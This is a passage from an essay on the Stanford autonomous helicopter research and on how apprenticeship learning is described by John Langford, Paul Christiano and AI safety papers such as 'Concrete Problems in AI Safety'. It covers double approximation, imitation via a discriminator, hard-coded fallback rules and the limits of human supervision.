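One defence of the looser accounts is that "apprenticeship learning" always meant more than inverse reinforcement learning. The title of the 2004 paper, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presents the second as a means to the first, and later papers use the term for other methods too. So insideHPC's biographical note on Abbeel correctly credits apprenticeship learning with the tic-toc and chaos manoeuvres.

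The defence doesn't help Arora and Doshi or Christian, who name inverse reinforcement learning specifically.

### Langford and Christiano on the algorithms

John Langford, a machine learning researcher, understood apprenticeship learning broadly from the start, describing it on his blog as "incorporating data from an expert" after Abbeel presented the 2005 paper at a conference (*Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*). He accurately summarised the loop of flying and refitting and kept the condition that the world must fit the theorem's assumptions.

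Langford argued that demonstrations make learning faster. If a task requires 20 choices in the right order, with two options each time, there are about a million possible sequences. A learner that guesses may need hundreds of thousands of tries, while one that sees a single demonstration can memorise the answer. Langford doesn't mention crashes, but Abbeel and Ng's main concern was that exploring could wreck the helicopter.

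He did raise a doubt about the method, which fits an approximate model and then computes an approximate policy from it. He cited a general principle that learning methods should avoid such "double approximation", and asked whether a program could combine the two steps. The worry was reasonable. Even Ross and Bagnell's 2012 method, which reduced the danger, still fitted a model first and then optimised a policy.

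Langford illustrated the post with a picture of the Stanford helicopter flying upside down under computer control. The 2003 inverted hover used an expert's data but did not test the 2005 theorem.

In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano compares the 2004 algorithm with his proposal for training an AI to act as a person would. In his account, Eva looks for a rule that distinguishes the behaviour of Hugh, the human expert, from that of Arthur, the learner. Arthur looks for behaviour that the rule will classify as Hugh's. In the 2004 algorithm, Eva's rule is the set of reward weights. Christiano notes that Abbeel and Ng call it a reward function but stress that it need not be the expert's real one.

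This explains why the first guess in the earlier hovering example rewarded rough handling. That was an absurd description of what the pilot wanted, but a sensible way to tell the pilot from policy A, which handled the controls more smoothly.

Christiano's comparison also shows why the algorithm has to take every earlier policy into account. If Eva considered only the latest one, policy B, her weights would be −0.10 for closeness and 0.40 for gentleness. Of the three policies in the example, A scores best under those weights, so Arthur would go back to A, and they could cycle through the same policies forever.

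He concludes that the algorithm imitates the expert even though it uses reinforcement learning. He writes that it will never do better than the expert and will copy every quirk that the features can measure. This is true of the final blend of policies if it matches the expert exactly, but individual policies along the way can do better. Policy C was as close to the target as the pilot and gentler on the controls. His conclusion also doesn't apply to the later airshows, for which the group used a different method to remove the pilot's errors.

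The two schemes differ when the learner can't do what the expert does. Christiano imagines a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star but the program can't learn to. Eva may then learn the rule that whoever collects a star is human, and Arthur may chase stars and score few points. Christiano suggests that the human inspect the rule, stop collecting stars and demonstrate again. The Stanford group had a similar problem with landings without engine power, and changed the recording instead of the pilot's flying.

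### Robot helicopters in AI safety writing

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential list of research problems by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, describes a hypothetical helicopter. When the helicopter gets too close to the ground, a hard-coded rule overrides its learned policy and makes it climb, for example by spinning its propellers.

That rule would be dangerous for an aerobatic helicopter, which may be upside down when the rule takes effect. Amodei and colleagues use the example to argue that such rules work only if designers know in advance what can go wrong. The Stanford group's first crash illustrates this better, because a rule about height would not have prevented it.

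"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggests that expert demonstrations might remove the need for exploration, the idea behind the 2005 theorem. It doesn't mention that recording a pilot carries risks too. It warns that programs in helicopter competitions may overfit to the particular catastrophes in a test, which fits Koppejan and Whiteson's defeat in 2009.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a helicopter switches to a hover policy if it flies too low or too fast. This kind of fallback did not work for Koppejan and Whiteson.

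Amodei and colleagues consider having a human rescue a quadcopter that is flying high enough to leave time for it. They doubt that people can check every risky action, because a program may act too often or too fast. The Stanford safety pilot avoided this difficulty by watching the flight as a whole. An expert could see when a manoeuvre was going wrong, though nobody could have approved twenty commands a second.

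Having a human in charge isn't enough if that person stops paying attention. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) discusses two accidents involving automated cars. In one, US investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture", which had made it normal to neglect its safety rules. In both, the main problem was that people had not engaged with the safety features, not that the features had malfunctioned. The switch on the Stanford transmitter protected against a pilot who let go of it, but a pilot could still hold it down without watching the helicopter.
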